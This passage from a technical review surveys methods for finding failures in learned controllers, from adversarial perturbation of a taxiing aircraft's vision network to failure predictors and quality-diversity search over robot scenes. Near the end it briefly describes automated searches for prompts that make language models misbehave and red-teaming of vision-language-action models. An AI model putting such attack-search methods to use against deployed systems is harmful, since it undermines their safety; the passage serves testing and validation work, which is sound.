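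### Pushing an aircraft off the taxiway

The car in the crosswalk experiment used a hand-written driving model, whereas Julian and colleagues applied AST to the neural network that steers a simulated Cessna from images of 8 by 16 pixels. In 400 ordinary runs, the aircraft had never ended more than about 1 m from the centre line.

The preprocessing software crops out the sky and the aircraft's nose, divides the rest of the image into 128 boxes, and averages the 16 brightest pixels in each box. It then shifts the values so that they average 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The network has only 32 hidden units, which makes it quick to analyse.

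A search over pixel changes would have to choose 128 numbers for every image. Julian and colleagues reduced this to one number, δ. Its magnitude limits how much any pixel may change, and its sign determines whether the rudder command goes up or down. A verification tool called Marabou then computes which pixel changes within that limit move the command furthest in that direction.

Given an image, a limit δ and a target ε, Marabou can only find a pattern that changes the command by at least ε or prove that none exists. To estimate the largest possible change, Julian and colleagues ran ten such queries at once with evenly spaced values of ε. They kept the interval between the largest ε for which a pattern existed and the smallest for which none did, and repeated the search within it until the interval was narrower than 0.003.

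Marabou reads the network's weights, so only the simulator is a black box in this study. A tester without the weights would have to replace Marabou with trial and error. Julian and colleagues also tried this, drawing 5,000 random patterns with δ = 0.035 for each image and using the one that changed the command most. This took about as long as a Marabou search. The aircraft never went more than 5 m off the centre line, short of the 10 m required for a failure.

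With Marabou and tree search, Julian and colleagues found no failure at δ = 0.020 or 0.027, but found one at 0.028, which is less than 3% of the brightness scale. Failures came more easily at larger δ. At 0.040, pushing the command in the same direction on every image was enough to make the aircraft leave the taxiway after 11 steps. At 0.035 this was not enough, so the search first turned the aircraft right and then sharply left, which took 21 steps. They point out that this way of failing is not obvious.

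The threshold between 0.027 and 0.028 applies to this search and starting point. Marabou's proofs cover one image at a time, so nothing proves that every sequence of smaller changes is safe.

Deep Q-learning, a form of deep reinforcement learning, also found failures at 0.035. It took 24 to 36 hours, compared with one to six hours for tree search, but the result worked from many starting positions instead of one.

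The most useful part of Julian and colleagues' study is their tracing of what caused the 21-step failure. In the images from that failure, the changes darkened the lines at the taxiway's edges. The aircraft also crossed the centre line in a gap between two dashes, where changes within the same pixel limit moved the rudder command much further than on earlier images. To test whether the gap mattered, they repeated the disturbance policy from other points along the taxiway. The aircraft reached the edge when it crossed between dashes and stayed on the taxiway otherwise.

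An engineer can act on this, for example by training on more images taken between dashes. Julian and colleagues suggest studying a second camera on the left wing, but they did not test a fix. They also changed the shrunken image instead of the camera's view. Many taxiways would produce the same shrunken image, so it is unclear what skid mark or shadow would have the same effect.

### What "most likely" means for the taxiing aircraft

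Julian and colleagues score each sequence by assuming that δ follows a normal distribution centred on zero, independently for each image. Their scores match the formula

steps × (−0.919 − ½(δ/0.01)²).

The sequence at 0.040 has stronger disturbances than the one at 0.035, but it scores −98, compared with −148 for the other, because it is shorter and each step adds a penalty.

This ranking depends on assumptions that have little to do with taxiways, such as the unit in which δ is measured. The −0.919 comes from the normal density with δ measured in standard deviations of 0.01. Measuring δ directly on the brightness scale changes the density and adds 4.605 to the score of every step. Because the densities of all steps are multiplied together, this helps a 26-step sequence more than an 11-step one. The last column of the table instead assumes that something lasting, such as a dirty lens, sets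 the size of the disturbance once for the whole run.

| δ | Steps to failure | Published score | Score with δ on the brightness scale | Score if the size is drawn once per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.028 | 26 | −126 | −6 | −4.8 |
| 0.029 | 24 | −123 | −12 | −5.1 |
| 0.035 | 21 | −148 | −51 | −7.0 |
| 0.040 | 11 | −98 | −47 | −8.9 |

The 11-step failure is the most likely in the published column, and the 26-step failure is the most likely in the other two. The unit would have no effect if an undisturbed step scored zero, as in Koren and colleagues' reward. The 11-step failure would then still rank first, at −88 against −101 for the next best. The result would still depend on how long a disturbance lasts, which could be determined only with data from real taxiways.

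The score also treats Marabou's worst pattern as no less likely than any other pattern of the same size. The 5,000 random patterns show that the worst one is unusual, so the published likelihoods are far too high for ordinary camera noise.

Even with the scoring fixed, the search did not find the best sequence. When it could choose between six values of δ from −0.035 to 0.035, it returned a 46-step failure that swung the aircraft back and forth across the centre line and scored −250. A better sequence was available, because the six values include the two that had already produced a score of −148, but adding weaker disturbances made the search harder.

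### An adversarial driver

Another way to keep failures realistic is to restrict the adversary's actions instead of scoring how likely they are. In *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies*, Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden (2020) simulate two cars on a straight motorway. A neural network drives the rear car and is meant to stay two seconds behind the front one. The adversary controls only the front car's acceleration, between −6 and 2 m/s², within a fixed range of speeds. Its reward at each step is 1 divided by the time gap between the cars, capped at 100, so the reward grows as the rear car gets closer.

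The adversary cannot alter the follower's sensors or swerve into it, so any collision means the follower has driven into the car ahead. Kuutti and colleagues chose this design partly because most collisions in the crosswalk study were the pedestrian's fault.

They tested two followers, one that had learned by imitating example driving and one that had learned by reinforcement learning. Both had trained on speeds from 17 to 30 m/s. For each follower and each of four speed ranges, they trained the adversary five times. Each training run had 2,500 episodes of up to five minutes.

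| Speed range of the car in front | Imitation follower, average collisions per 2,500 episodes | Reinforcement-learning follower, average collisions per 2,500 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 17–30 m/s | 487 | 0 |
| 12–30 m/s | 800 | 0 |
| 17–35 m/s | 315 | 1.2 |
| 12–35 m/s | 644 | 2.0 |

Against the adversary, the imitation follower had 11,227 collisions in total and the other follower had 16. Earlier, each had driven for ten hours behind a car whose manoeuvres people had designed, with randomised details, and neither had a collision. The imitation follower had even looked safer in those tests, with a smallest gap of 1.7 seconds compared with 1.1 for the other follower.

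The comparison with the ten-hour tests exaggerates how much guidance helped. Within the followers' training speeds, the adversary needed an average of 563 episodes, or about 47 hours of driving, to cause its first collision. Even in the easiest speed range it needed about 20 hours, so a ten-hour test could have missed these collisions because it was short. A fair baseline would be a car in front that accelerates and brakes at random for the same 8,000 hours, but Kuutti and colleagues did not run one.

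The collisions revealed a fault in the imitation follower, which keeps accelerating whenever the gap is longer than two seconds, even if the car ahead is already braking hard. In one training run, the adversary repeatedly sped up and slowed down until the follower was approaching fast, then braked as hard as it could. In another, it slowed both cars down, accelerated away, and braked once the follower had sped up to catch it. Each run produced a single tactic, so a tester who trained the adversary once would have seen only one of them.

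### Searching over the scene

The adversary can also set up the scene before the run and not change it during the run. In *SADA*, Hamdi, Müller and Ghanem (2020) tested a network that drives from camera images in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They varied the camera's height and tilt, and the weather. They scored the network by the share of five routes it completed, and counted a setting as a failure if the network completed three or fewer.

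Their method first runs the network in 1,000 random settings and keeps the 100 where it performs worst. It then trains a generative adversarial network (GAN) on those 100. One part of the GAN, the generator, produces settings, and the other part is trained to distinguish them from the real failures. After training, the generator can produce new settings that resemble the failures. In an optional second round, they add the generated settings to the original 1,000 and train again. They also tested a network that detects objects in images and one that flies a racing drone. For the drone, they varied the track by moving three to five points that define its shape.

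The table gives the share of proposed settings that made the network fail.

| Method | Driving straight | One turn | Full navigation | Drone, 3 points | Drone, 4 points | Drone, 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random settings | 8% | 18% | 48% | 22% | 30% | 16% |
| Gaussian process | 100% | 100% | 100% | 74% | 94% | 44% |
| GAN, one round | 100% | 98% | 98% | 42% | 94% | 86% |
| GAN, two rounds | 100% | 100% | 100% | 86% | 98% | 92% |

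On the driving tasks, the GAN had no advantage over a Gaussian process. With only three quantities to vary, the dangerous settings are easy to learn. The GAN did much better on the five-point tracks, which take ten numbers to describe. It also did better on object detection, which has eight quantities to vary, reaching 80.5% in two rounds against 45% for the Gaussian process.

These percentages leave out the 1,000 initial runs. At about 15 minutes each, those runs take some 250 hours per driving task, and they already contain between 106 and 463 failures. The GAN therefore had plenty of examples to learn from, but it would not if the controller failed only once in 100,000 runs. The percentages also don't measure variety, because a generator that proposed the same bad setting 100 times would score 100%. Hamdi and colleagues checked for this by plotting the generated settings and comparing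 them with the nearest training examples.

They found that the driving network was insensitive to weather but very sensitive to small changes in the camera's height and tilt. This is useful to a manufacturer who wants to put the same network in another car, but less useful for estimating risk in a car whose camera is fixed in place.

### What access to gradients adds

All these searches rely on scores, whereas a gradient shows directly which way to change each disturbance. *Gray-box Adversarial Testing for Control Systems with Machine Learning Component* (Yaghoubi and Fainekos, 2018) compared the two approaches on a simulated steam condenser controlled by a recurrent neural network. The tester may vary the steam flow between 3.99 and 4.01, and the pressure must stay between 87 and 87.5 from the 30th to the 35th second.

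Each run gets a margin, which is positive if the pressure stays within the limits and negative if it doesn't. The search then works backwards:

1. Run the simulation and find the moment t* when the pressure comes closest to breaking the limit.
2. Ask the modelling software for linear approximations of the whole system along the run. These have the form ẋ = A(t)x + B(t)w, where x is the state and w the steam flow.
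3. Set λ(t*) to the difference between the state at t* and the nearest state that would break the limit. Trace it back in time with λ̇ = −A(t)ᵀλ.
4. Change the flow at every earlier moment by a small multiple of −B(t)ᵀλ(t), and run the simulation again.

Step 3 computes how much effect a small push at each earlier moment would have at t*. One simulation and its linear approximations therefore give a direction in which to change the entire input signal. A black-box search would have to try changes at different moments separately.

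Yaghoubi and Fainekos ran each search 50 times, with a limit of 60 seconds per run. Random sampling and simulated annealing, a standard black-box method, never found a failure and used 600 simulations per run. With gradient steps added, both found a failure in all 50 runs, after an average of 87 simulations for random sampling and 62 for simulated annealing.

Starting from three constant steam flows, the gradient alone cut the margin from around 0.2 to about 0.0003 but never below zero, because it stopped at the nearest low point. The random part of the search had to provide better starting points. The failures were also slight, with an average margin of about −0.002 in a permitted band 0.5 wide, which matters if the simulator's pressure is not accurate to that level.

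Yaghoubi and Fainekos call the method grey-box because it needs the linear approximations but not the network's weights. It works for networks with smooth activation functions, while Julian and colleagues' network had piecewise-linear ones, which suit a tool like Marabou. In both studies, a comparable search without inside information found no failures. Each study tested a single small system, so the size of the advantage may not carry over to a large driving network.

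### Generative models that sample failures

More recently, researchers have tried to produce a range of failures in proportion to how likely they are. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Wang, Schlichting and colleagues, 2025) does this for a simulated car crossing a junction while a second car arrives from one of four roads. The car under test detects the other through a noisy sensor, which reports two coordinates of position and two of velocity. Each run has 23 observations, so a sequence of sensor errors contains 92 numbers.

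A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into realistic samples by removing the noise in small steps. Here the samples are sequences of sensor errors. The model also takes the cars' starting state and a target distance, which is how close the cars should come. Training works as follows:

1. Draw sensor errors from the assumed noise distribution, simulate the runs, and record the smallest distance between the cars in each.
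2. Train the model on these runs and set a cutoff at the closest 10%.
3. Ask the model for new errors with target distances between zero and the cutoff, and simulate them.
4. Lower the cutoff to the closest 10% of the new runs, and train on every run so far that falls below it.
5. Repeat until the cutoff reaches zero or stops changing.

The model therefore learns from near misses before its training data include any collisions. It needs no recorded crashes, unlike several earlier generative methods that learn from driving logs.

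To get a baseline for checking the model, Wang and colleagues ran ordinary random simulations on a computer cluster for three weeks. About one run in 1,300 ended in a collision when the second car came from the north, but only one in 690,000 did when it came from the south, so they needed 707 million runs to collect 1,028 collisions there. They then measured how often the model's samples caused collisions, how well those collisions matched the common types, and how much of the full variety they covered. They report that the model covers a wide variety of failures and needs far fewer simulations than random testing. Training it for the southern road took about 16 hours on one graphics card.

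The check was necessary because the training procedure doesn't guarantee the right proportions. From the second round on, the model trains mostly on its own samples, and the published algorithm does not reweight them by how likely the sensor errors were. A tester with a slow simulator could not run 707 million simulations to check whether the proportions were right. The collision rates describe only the benchmark, because the car under test ran a rule-based driving model and Wang and colleagues chose the noise level to get a reasonable number of failures.

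They trained a separate model for each of the four roads. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025), which uses such models to help a car plan safer manoeuvres, reports that with a single model, collisions with cars from the north quickly filled the training data and the model overlooked the other roads. In Wang and colleagues' random runs, northern collisions were about 520 times as frequent as southern ones, so a rule that always keeps the closest 10% of runs would rarely keep a southern collision.

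Treating each road separately works because a junction's four roads are obvious. This doesn't help with a kind of failure nobody has thought of. Dangerous runs between dashes on a taxiway, for example, would have been hard to separate in advance.

Other recent methods start from a guess about where the failures are. *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (2025) starts with a learned failure predictor and corrects it as results come in, but a poor initial predictor can slow the search. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) starts with the tasks that look hardest. If those reveal no failure, it spreads the tests evenly over all the conditions, on the grounds that failures tend to occur in connected regions and spreading tests widely is the best way to hit a region whose location is unknown.

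## Experiments in simulation: learning a failure predictor for a trained agent

A failure predictor learns from examples of failure, but a good controller rarely fails. The humanoid that Uesato and colleagues tested fell about once in 110,000 episodes, so 300,000 episodes would produce only about three falls, far too few to train a classifier. Wang and colleagues' diffusion model moves from near misses to failures, but a search cannot do that here because each episode ends only in a pass or a fail.

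### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

Reinforcement-learning researchers call a trained controller an agent. An agent fails often while it learns, and Uesato and colleagues trained their predictor on the record of those failures. For each training episode, they stored the starting condition, the outcome, how far training had progressed, and how much random noise the training program was adding to the agent's actions. The predictor estimates the chance of failure from all of this except the outcome, so its estimates can differ between early and late versions of the agent.

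They left out the beginning of training, when the agent failed very often, and kept the last 150,000 episodes for the racing car and the last 200,000 for the humanoid. *Rare event failure test case generation in Learning-Enabled-Controllers* (2022) uses the same method and also drops the early failures.

A toy model explains why this might work. Suppose the chance that version θ fails from starting condition x is a product,

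f*(x, θ) = g(x) h(θ),

where g describes how dangerous the condition is and h how weak the version is. For example, an early humanoid might fall in 20% of runs from a crouch and 2% from an upright pose, and the final one in 0.02% and 0.002%. The crouch is ten times as dangerous for both, but the early version provides a thousand times as many falls from which to learn this.

The predictor may still be badly wrong about h for the final version, because that version rarely fails. This does no harm in the toy model. A search runs the condition with the highest score, and multiplying every score by the same number doesn't change which condition that is. A constant factor also cancels in the estimate of a failure probability, so only the relative sizes of the predictor's scores matter.

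Uesato and colleagues do not claim that real agents follow this formula exactly. They acknowledge that the method is insufficient if the final agent's failures look nothing like those of the earlier versions.

### How many tests the predictor saved

For each test, the search drew 1,000 random tracks or 10,000 random poses and ran the agent on the one with the highest score. The table gives medians over five agents, with the range in brackets. The times are for typical agents.

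| | Racing car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Random tests to the first failure | 1,000 (200–2,700) | 110,000 (60,000–180,000) |
| Guided tests to the first failure | 5 (3–11) | 33 (19–56) |
| Reduction in tests | 198-fold (65–250) | 3,100-fold (2,100–3,800) |
| Time with random testing | 2.7 hours | 77 hours |
| Time with guided testing | 1.1 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Time to train the predictor | 5 minutes | 70 minutes |
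| Speed-up including that training | 27-fold | 61-fold |

The speed-up in hours is much smaller than the reduction in tests, mostly because training the predictor takes time. Scoring candidate poses also raises the time per humanoid test from about 2.5 seconds to about 11. But the tester trains the predictor only once, so the training time matters less when the search is for more falls. Finding ten falls would take about 770 hours with random tests and a little over two hours with guided ones, a 355-fold speed-up.

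It was hard to make these agents fail. The developers had trained the car on tracks with sharper turns than it would meet in testing, which cut its failure rate about 20-fold. For the humanoid, Uesato and colleagues tested the version of each agent that their guided estimates rated safest. If anything, this selection puts the predictor at a disadvantage, since it favours versions in which the predictor had found few falls.

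The reduction in tests was smaller for measuring how often the agents fail. To get within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time, the guided estimator needed 750 tests for the car, while random testing needed 11,000, a 14-fold reduction. For the humanoid, they needed 15,000 and 510,000, a 34-fold reduction. The 510,000 random tests are about what we should expect, because this accuracy takes enough tests to produce roughly five failures.

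Guided estimates can also help a developer choose which version to release. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid from different points in its training. After 500,000 random episodes, 36 of the 50 had never fallen, so random testing could not rank those 36. The guided estimator chose a version more than three times as robust. Taking the last version would have been a poor choice, because the failure rate rose as well as fell during training. Approximating the true failure rates for this comparison took 8 million random episodes and 231 days of processor time, and even then two versions had not fallen.

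### Why finding a failure gains more than measuring a rate

As in the fog example, a search for one failure can be limited to the most dangerous conditions, but an estimate of the failure rate must also account for less dangerous ones.

Uesato and colleagues repeated the humanoid search with more and fewer candidate poses, and we can use their results to estimate how the falls are distributed. When the predictor is used to choose the riskiest of 10,000 poses, the chosen pose is typically among the most dangerous 0.01%. If such poses lead to a fall once in 33 tests, they produce about 3 falls per million ordinary episodes. Falls total about 9 per million episodes, so these poses account for roughly a third of them.

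| Candidate poses per test | Tests to the first fall (median) | Approximate share of all falls that come from such poses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 173 | 64% |
| 10,000 | 33 | 33% |
| 100,000 | 11 | 10% |

With 100,000 candidates, the search finds falls about 10,000 times as often as chance, but only from poses that account for a tenth of the falls. Estimating the overall fall rate requires many tests on the remaining poses, where each test is much less likely to end in a fall, so even the square-root rule saves far fewer tests than a search does.

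### Whether weak and strong agents fail alike

The simplest test of this assumption is to run the finished agent on the starting conditions where it failed during training. Uesato and colleagues did this as a baseline, starting with the most recent failures. For the humanoid, it took a median of 10,000 tests to find a fall, about 11 times fewer than random testing but 300 times more than the predictor. One of the five humanoids passed every such test. For the car, fewer than 20 of the tracks it had failed on in training could occur under the operating distribution, and the finished car passed them all.

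So the finished agents had learned to handle nearly all the exact conditions under which they had once failed. The predictor still found failures quickly, which suggests that the remaining failures lie in the same regions as the old ones.

Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, also rely on the idea that conditions like those that caused failures in training stay dangerous for the finished agent. They tested agents on three tasks: parking a car, keeping a humanoid on its feet, and driving round a track using camera images. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DreamTest*, checked the idea directly on versions of the same tasks. They ran the finished agents on most of the conditions in the training logs and found that the agents now succeeded in 71 parking, 439 humanoid and 227 driving conditions that had been recorded as failures.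 From their reported failure rates, we can estimate how well a result in training predicts the finished agent's result under the same conditions.

| Task | Old failures that failed again | Old passes that now failed |
|---|---|---|
| Parking | about 40% | about 0.5% |
| Humanoid | about 41% | about 4% |
| Driving | about 62% | about 6% |

A condition that had caused a failure in training was about ten times as likely to cause one again as a condition the agent had passed, and nearly 90 times as likely in parking. Some of the changes in outcome may be due to chance, since each condition was rerun only once.

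Xu and colleagues also tested their predictor on both sets of results. They had trained it only on the old set, but it ranked the finished agents' failures almost as well. The AUC fell from 0.83 to 0.82 in parking and hardly changed in the other two tasks.

This is good evidence that related versions share weaknesses, but the versions were similar in strength. The humanoid failed in 7.0% of the logged episodes and 6.6% of the new runs, and the driving agent failed slightly more often in the new runs than in the log. For an agent that has become hundreds of times safer than its earlier versions, the main evidence still comes from the 2018 experiments.

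Systems that merely do the same job are less likely to share weaknesses. Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Transfer Learning for Efficient Iterative Safety Validation*, distinguish a single system that improves over time from several systems that are equally competent but behave differently. They simulated both cases at a pedestrian crossing, using a rule-based car with a blind spot. The improving car's blind spot shrank from 30° to 6° over ten versions, while each of the equally competent cars had its blind spot in a different direction.

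They trained an adversary to control the pedestrian, and reused what it had learned against earlier cars. If Q(s) lists how promising each disturbance is in state s, their method estimates it as

Q(s) = w₀(s)Q_new(s) + Σ wᵢ(s)Qᵢ(s),

where the Qᵢ come from earlier cars, the program learns Q_new from scratch, and the weights add up to 1. The weights depend on the state, so the adversary can use old knowledge where it still applies and ignore it elsewhere. For cars with different blind spots, they also had to let the program learn how to transform the old estimates. This reuse could shorten training and improve the final result, but simply continuing to train the old adversary often ended worse than starting from scratch.

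A tester who borrows failures from a different robot policy might learn which tasks are hard, but not which scenes to test. *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* (2026) reports 510 episodes in which an agent based on GPT-6 Astra worked with each of two learned robot policies. Both combinations failed in 164 episodes, compared with the 168 expected if their failures were independent within each task. Within a task, one combination's failure in a particular scene was therefore almost no help in predicting whether the other would fail there.

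### What the predictor can miss, and who can use it

A predictor may miss some failures. In response, Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests in parallel, and they also point out that a predictor trained on weaker agents usually overestimates the chance of failure. This overestimation protects the tester only if it raises the scores of neglected conditions relative to the others.

Their humanoid predictor does this for unfamiliar poses. It looks up the 32 most similar poses in the training record and gives each a weight that shrinks with its distance. The score is

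(b + W_fail) / (2b + W_all),

where W_fail is the total weight of the neighbours that led to a fall, W_all the total weight of all 32, and b a constant that the predictor learns. For a pose unlike any in the record, both weights are close to zero and the score is close to ½. This is a very high score for a humanoid that falls so rarely, so the estimator will test such poses often.

The predictor could miss a failure if the last stage of training made the agent worse at a pose that earlier versions handled well. Similar poses in the record would mostly be successes, so the pose would get a low score. The humanoid's failure rate rose and fell during training, which shows that later training can make an agent less safe.

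The method also needs the training record. A developer already has one, but a regulator or a customer testing someone else's controller may not, and they can't recreate it from the finished controller alone. Biagiola and Tonella point out that a network trained by supervised learning, such as one that imitates recorded driving, learns offline, so it leaves no record of its own attempts.

### Newer predictors for learned controllers

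Biagiola and Tonella alter a condition step by step to raise its predicted chance of failure, whereas Uesato and colleagues only choose among randomly drawn conditions. Biagiola and Tonella's program, Indago, can start from a failure in the training log and calculate which part of the condition most affects the prediction. In the parking task, it might then change the car's starting position or fill another parking space. Fixed rules exclude impossible tests, such as one where the target space already contains a car.

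Across the three tasks, Indago found 50% more failures than choosing among random conditions, and the agents' behaviour in them was 74% more varied. Some of the gain may come from rediscovering old failures. Xu and colleagues note that earlier comparisons counted every failure, even when the search had started from known ones. In one of their driving searches, an average of 36.8 of 50 tests failed, but 33 of those were exact copies of failures in the training log. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025) extends Indago by making variety a second goal of the search.

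The predictors described so far go straight from the starting condition to a chance of failure. Xu and colleagues use more of the training log, including what the agent observed and did at every step. They train a world model, a network that predicts how an episode will unfold. Given a new condition, it repeatedly predicts the agent's next action and the resulting state, without running the agent or the simulator. At each step t, it also estimates the chance dₜ that the episode ends there and the chance yₜ that such an ending is a failure. The score for one imagined episode is

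Σ Sₜ₋₁ dₜ yₜ,

where Sₜ₋₁ is the chance that the episode has lasted that long. The final score is the average over several imagined episodes.

Each method had 50 simulator runs, and only failures that were not in the training log counted. The table compares the best search using DreamTest with the best search using an earlier type of predictor, averaging the scores of ten trained models in both cases.

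| Task | Random testing | Best earlier predictor | DreamTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 0.5 | 11.2 | 14.5 |
| Humanoid | 4 or fewer | 17.6 | 21.5 |
| Driving | fewer than 1 | 6.8 | 12.2 |

The advantage over earlier predictors is statistically significant for parking and driving but not for the humanoid. Imagining the episode also made no significant difference to how well the model ranked humanoid failures, but without the imagined episodes, average precision in ranking driving failures fell from 0.39 to 0.18. Xu and colleagues suggest that the starting pose largely determines whether the humanoid stays up, whereas whether a car fails depends on a long series of interactions with its surroundings.

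Random testing found surprisingly few failures in driving. The finished agent failed on 12.8% of the rerun tracks from the log, a rate that would give about six failures in 50 tests. The randomly generated tracks were probably easier than the logged ones, so the comparison with earlier predictors is more informative than the comparison with random testing.

Training one world model takes between 20 minutes and an hour, and the results in the table needed ten models. The training time is worthwhile if each test takes minutes or needs a physical robot, but not if the simulator is fast and the agent fails often.

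### Bayesian safety validation

A tester without a training log has to build the predictor from tests of the finished system. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, by Moss and colleagues, presents a method that fits a Gaussian process to the pass and fail results so far. For every untested condition x, this model gives a predicted chance of failure f̂(x) and an uncertainty σ̂(x). A Gaussian process can output any real number, so a logistic function converts its output to a probability between 0 and 1.

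Each round chooses three new tests:

1. **Exploration.** Test the condition where σ̂(x) · p(x)^(1/αt) is largest. Here p(x) is the operating density, t the number of the round and α a constant. Early rounds favour likely conditions, and this preference fades as t grows, so the search eventually covers the whole space.
2. **Boundary refinement.** Test where f̂(x)(1 − f̂(x)) + 0.1σ̂(x) is largest, with the same weighting by p(x). The first term peaks where the predicted chance of failure is ½, at the edge of a failure region.
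3. **Failure sampling.** Draw a condition from the operating distribution, but only from the region where f̂(x) + 0.1σ̂(x) is at least ½. These are the conditions the model expects to fail, with some allowance for its uncertainty.

The tester then runs the system on all three, refits the model and repeats. If the system always gives the same result under the same condition, the tester calculates the failure probability from the final model. For problems with two variables, Moss and colleagues lay a grid of 250,000 points over all the conditions, add up the operating density at the points where the model predicts failure, and divide by the total density over the grid.

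On three artificial problems with known failure probabilities, the method's estimates were all within 1% of the true value after 999 tests. Fitting the same model to 999 evenly distributed random tests gave errors of 26%, 17% and 5%.

Another experiment shows why the method needs more than one way to choose tests. It allowed 90 tests on an artificial system with two separate square failure regions, one less likely than the other.

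| Tests chosen by | Share of tests that failed | Error in the failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration only | 4% | 4% |
| Boundary refinement only | 41% | 94% |
| Failure sampling only | 71% | 22% |
| All three | 30% | 4% |

Failure sampling alone found the most failures but gave a poor estimate of how often they occur. Exploration alone estimated the rate almost as well as all three together but found far fewer failures.

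The main application was a neural network that detects runways in images from an aircraft's front camera. The search varied the angle of approach between 1° and 7° and the distance to the runway between 0.1 and 4 nautical miles. A flight simulator rendered an image for each combination, and a test counted as a failure if the network missed the runway. Of 999 tests, 571 were failures, whereas the same number of random tests would have found about six, given the estimated failure probability of 0.58%.

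The search finds failures efficiently, but this result does not establish that the estimate is accurate. The estimate counts only failures that the model predicts, so it leaves out any failure region the model misses, and Moss and colleagues do not know the detector's true failure rate. If that rate is 0.58%, testing about 10,000 random images would have measured it independently to within roughly 13% of its value. The detector is also only one part of a landing system and processed single images, so the experiment did not test whether missing a runway would lead to a bad landing.

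The method can start without any known failures because it searches the whole range of conditions, not just the likely ones. In one artificial problem, 252,500 random draws from the operating distribution were too few to estimate the failure probability, but about a third of tests spread evenly across the conditions failed. The failures were rare only because the conditions that cause them were unlikely, so exploration found them easily.

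The humanoid is harder to test because it rarely falls from any pose, and each pose has dozens of joint angles. Exploration would probably find few falls, and a grid over so many variables is impossible. The time to fit an ordinary Gaussian process also grows with the cube of the number of tests. Moss and colleagues suggest adding variables such as the weather and the time of day, but they demonstrated the method with at most two variables.

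Other recent methods also learn from tests of the finished system, and Renganathan and Booth use a Gaussian process for this too. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) fits its first models to 10 random tests of a robot, then uses them to choose 60 more in batches of three. Starting with so few tests is practical only if failures are common enough to appear within a few dozen tests.

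## Experiments with robot policies: finding many different failures instead of one

A vision-language-action model controls a robot from camera images and a written instruction, such as "pick up the bowl next to the plate". The best models complete nearly all the standard tasks in a simulator, but they often fail after a small change to the lighting, the camera or the position of an object. Their failures are therefore much easier to find than the humanoid's falls, but it is harder to find failures that differ from one another than to find any failure at all.

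A search that rewards only failure tends to keep finding the same one. For example, a robot arm might fail in three of four runs when the lamp is low and in two of four when the camera is tilted. Scenes with a low lamp then score higher than scenes with a tilted camera. Once the search has found the low lamp, an optimiser such as CMA-ES, which shifts its samples towards the best results so far, will move further towards such scenes. A developer who retrains the robot on those failures may fix the lamp problem without learning about the camera problem.

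*Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) reports that adaptive stress testing tends to converge repeatedly on a single failure, and that adding a reward for unfamiliar trajectories produced a more varied set of failures. *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023) describes a search for prompts that make language models respond badly. Without the reward for variety, the search produced a very narrow set of prompts, including one that was little more than "would you" repeated.

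### How quality-diversity search works

Quality-diversity search divides the possible inputs into cells and looks for the best example in each cell, instead of the best one overall. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) uses it to find varied prompts that cause language models to misbehave. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies it to the scene in front of a robot, with a method called Q-DEG.

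In Q-DEG, 25 numbers describe a scene. Six set the camera's position and angle, three the position of the light, and six the colours of the table and of reflections. The other ten give the positions of the objects. Each round of the search has five steps:

1. Draw eight scenes from a normal distribution over the 25 numbers.
2. Repair any scene that no longer fits the instruction.
3. Run the robot four times in each scene and record the share of runs that fail.
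4. Use the robot model's internal activations to assign the scene to a cell.
5. Score the scene against a threshold for that cell, and use CMA-ES to shift the distribution towards high-scoring scenes.

The repair step prevents false failures. If the instruction mentions the bowl next to the plate and a new scene puts them far apart, the program moves the objects as little as possible until they are close again. It also subtracts the squared size of the correction from the scene's score, which steers the search away from invalid scenes.

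To choose the cell, Q-DEG reads the activations at the start of each run from the model's last layer before the action output. Depending on the model, there are between 1,024 and 4,096 activations. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, reduces them to two numbers that keep about half of the variation, and Q-DEG divides the resulting plane into a grid of 100 by 100 cells. Q-DEG is therefore not fully black-box, and a tester without access to the activations would need another way to group the scenes.

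The cells also group scenes by how the network responds to the first image, which may have little to do with why the robot fails. A scene with a red table and one with a blue table could fall into different cells even if the gripper misses the bowl for the same reason in both.

### A threshold for each cell

The simplest score would be how much a scene improves on the highest failure rate found so far in its cell. But with only four runs per scene, the failure rate can take very few values, so many scenes would tie and CMA-ES would learn little from them. Q-DEG instead gives each cell a threshold t that starts at zero and rises slowly. A scene with failure rate P scores P − t, and the threshold then changes to

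0.9t + 0.1 × max(P, t).

Suppose that all the low-lamp scenes in the earlier example fall into one cell, and the policy fails in three of four runs on each scene. The first scene scores 0.75 − 0 = 0.75, and the threshold rises to 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075. The second scene scores 0.75 − 0.075 = 0.675.

| Low-lamp scene | Threshold before | Score | Threshold after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0 | 0.750 | 0.075 |
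| 2nd | 0.075 | 0.675 | 0.143 |
| 3rd | 0.143 | 0.608 | 0.203 |
| 4th | 0.203 | 0.547 | 0.258 |
| 5th | 0.258 | 0.492 | 0.307 |

The first tilted-camera scene falls into an empty cell and scores 0.5, more than the fifth low-lamp scene. So after four low-lamp scenes, the search gains more from tilting the camera, even though this causes fewer failures.

### Scenes where every run fails

If all four runs in a scene fail, Q-DEG records a failure rate of zero, because Zhao and colleagues want to retrain the robot on its own successful runs and such a scene provides none.

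The rule makes Q-DEG favour scenes that the robot can sometimes manage. If the true chance of failure in a scene is f, all four runs fail with probability f⁴, so the average recorded rate is f − f⁴. This is largest when f is about 0.63. A scene that makes the robot fail 90% of the time gets a zero in about two out of three evaluations.

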